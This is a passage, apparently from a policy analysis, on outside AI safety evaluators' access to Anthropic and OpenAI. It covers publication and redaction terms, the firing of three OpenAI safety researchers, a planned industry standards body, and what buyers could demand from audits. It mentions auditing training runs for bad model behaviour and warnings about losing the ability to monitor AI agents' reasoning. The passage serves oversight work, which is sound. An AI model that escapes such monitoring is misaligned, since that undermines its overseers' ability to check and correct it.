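| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold material for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
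| Talking to staff | METR has asked developers to allow private interviews | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic became more open during the talks. In June, before the pledges, METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol opened with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. Anthropic's agreement to let METR publish without a veto is therefore a real change, and it followed a public scandal rather than a customer's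 demand.

Few of Anthropic's assessors get these terms. The company is creating three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. In the lowest, assessors investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in that tier and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons.

Apollo Research has negotiated the right to explain its limits in public, which its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". If OpenAI removes evidence, Apollo can tell readers how that affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

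METR has a much smaller task at OpenAI than at Anthropic. It will look for bad behaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest of its kind, and can set its own priorities within that run. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on further agreement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the work but objects that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The Illinois audits are supposed to examine this from 2028.

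Assessors may also miss things that employees would tell them informally. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four teams has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It plans to give Transluce broader access for a second assessment in early 2027. Transluce will also report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so outsiders can see whether the relationship has deepened.

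### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

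Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he feared the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR.

OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what they described in their public letter. OpenAI gave no details, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. It did sign an agreement with METR in November, so the complete break that Balesni feared did not happen.

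The dismissals could make audits less informative even if OpenAI's account is true. An employee who doesn't know exactly what her colleagues did wrong may tell assessors as little as possible, to be safe. Balesni says former colleagues are afraid to speak, though he is not a neutral witness. Written rules on what staff may tell assessors, and a ban on punishing anyone who follows them, would protect employees and give the company a clear basis for acting against real leaks.

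### Who is writing the standard

The developers may write the standard themselves. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the three companies plan a body called SAFA, modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The fullest account is in Chinese. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 (2026) relays a 24 September report from the technology publication The Information. The founders hoped to launch SAFA at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

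SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, work out how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and accredit independent auditors. The companies being audited would have helped decide which auditors qualified. A buyer in another country could then require an audit by a SAFA-accredited firm without knowing much about AI, and the standard could spread quickly.

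The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. American law requires most stockbrokers to join FINRA, which a government agency supervises. The three developers turned to SAFA after their attempts to build a joint scheme with the government stalled. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be covered at first, and some people in the industry fear that SAFA will shut smaller competitors out of writing the rules.

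The planners considered METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a scientific adviser, although they had not yet approached everyone on their list. Her expertise would probably improve the standard. But the head of an assessor would then be advising on the rules for accrediting assessors, so SAFA would need a way to keep her out of decisions that affect METR.

Evaluators have been drafting rules too. In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking developers to use assessors with full editorial control, admit several groups, and give them the same access as their own safety staff. Transluce will use AEF-1, the evaluators' own voluntary standard, to describe the conditions of its work at OpenAI. OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) in May to help shape the standards that emerge.

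No single company controls the formal international standards process. ISO and IEC, which publish ISO/IEC 42001, write standards through committees of national standards bodies, which must reach broad agreement. But this takes years, and the committees can agree more easily on how a company should document its decisions than on what a model must never do.

Congress could overtake all of them with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July and which would bring IVOs into federal law. Fathom helped draft the bill, and OpenAI has told one of the sponsors that it supports the IVO provision. Developers may support such a law because they want one clear national rule or because they expect to pass the test easily, and a buyer can't tell which from their support alone.

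A legal requirement wouldn't guarantee thorough work either. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to comply with a law. Some of the 15 assurance experts and practitioners whom Groves and colleagues interviewed felt that standards often narrow assessments and what they achieve. The interviewees disagreed about who should certify assessors, and some doubted that certification would make their work more effective.

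### What a demanding buyer should specify

A certificate is informative only if careless developers are less likely to get it than careful ones. Suppose eight out of ten developers are careful, and an audit passes all eight. If it passes careless developers 90% of the time, the chance that a certified developer is careful is about 82%, hardly better than the 80% a buyer would assume without the audit. If it passes careless developers only 10% of the time, the chance rises to about 98%. A buyer can't observe these pass rates directly, but it can write terms that make a careless developer more likely to fail.

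| | What a developer could offer in answer to a vague request | What the buyer could specify |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A few days with the public version | Enough time; internal models; the version with the fewest safeguards; private talks with staff |
| Scope | One product or one training run | The company's practices, and freedom to follow up unexpected problems |
| Publication | A summary that the developer approves | The assessor's own conclusions, with every redaction and refused request marked |
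| Independence | An assessor that the developer picks and pays | An assessor that buyers accept, pooled funding where possible, and disclosure of other business |
| Power to fail | A description of the tests | A verdict against stated criteria, and a consequence if it is bad |

Developers have legitimate reasons to resist some of this. An assessor who has seen a company's training methods could pass them to a competitor, and a published flaw could help an attacker. But the buyer only needs to know whether the assessor saw those details and whether any redaction affected the conclusion. Apollo's terms at OpenAI already allow it to explain whether redactions affected its conclusion, so a bank or a health ministry that asked for this would have a precedent.

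The scope of an audit matters as much as the auditor's access. METR can investigate OpenAI's largest training run in depth and still learn little about how the company protects its weights or decides on releases. A buyer worried about rushed releases should ask for an audit of the last few release decisions, including what the developer's safety staff advised at the time.

The 2026 arrangements don't give assessors the power to fail a developer. As the parties describe them, Anthropic's agreement with METR and OpenAI's with Apollo give the assessors the right to report but not to stop a release. A buyer can partly make up for this in its own contract, for example by reserving the right to suspend payments or refuse the next model if the assessor finds a serious problem and the developer doesn't fix it within 60 days. The assessor wouldn't then need a veto, but it would have to state clearly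 whether the developer had passed.

The contract should also require the assessor to come back and test the repair. METR and Redwood had not done this at OpenAI when they published their summary.
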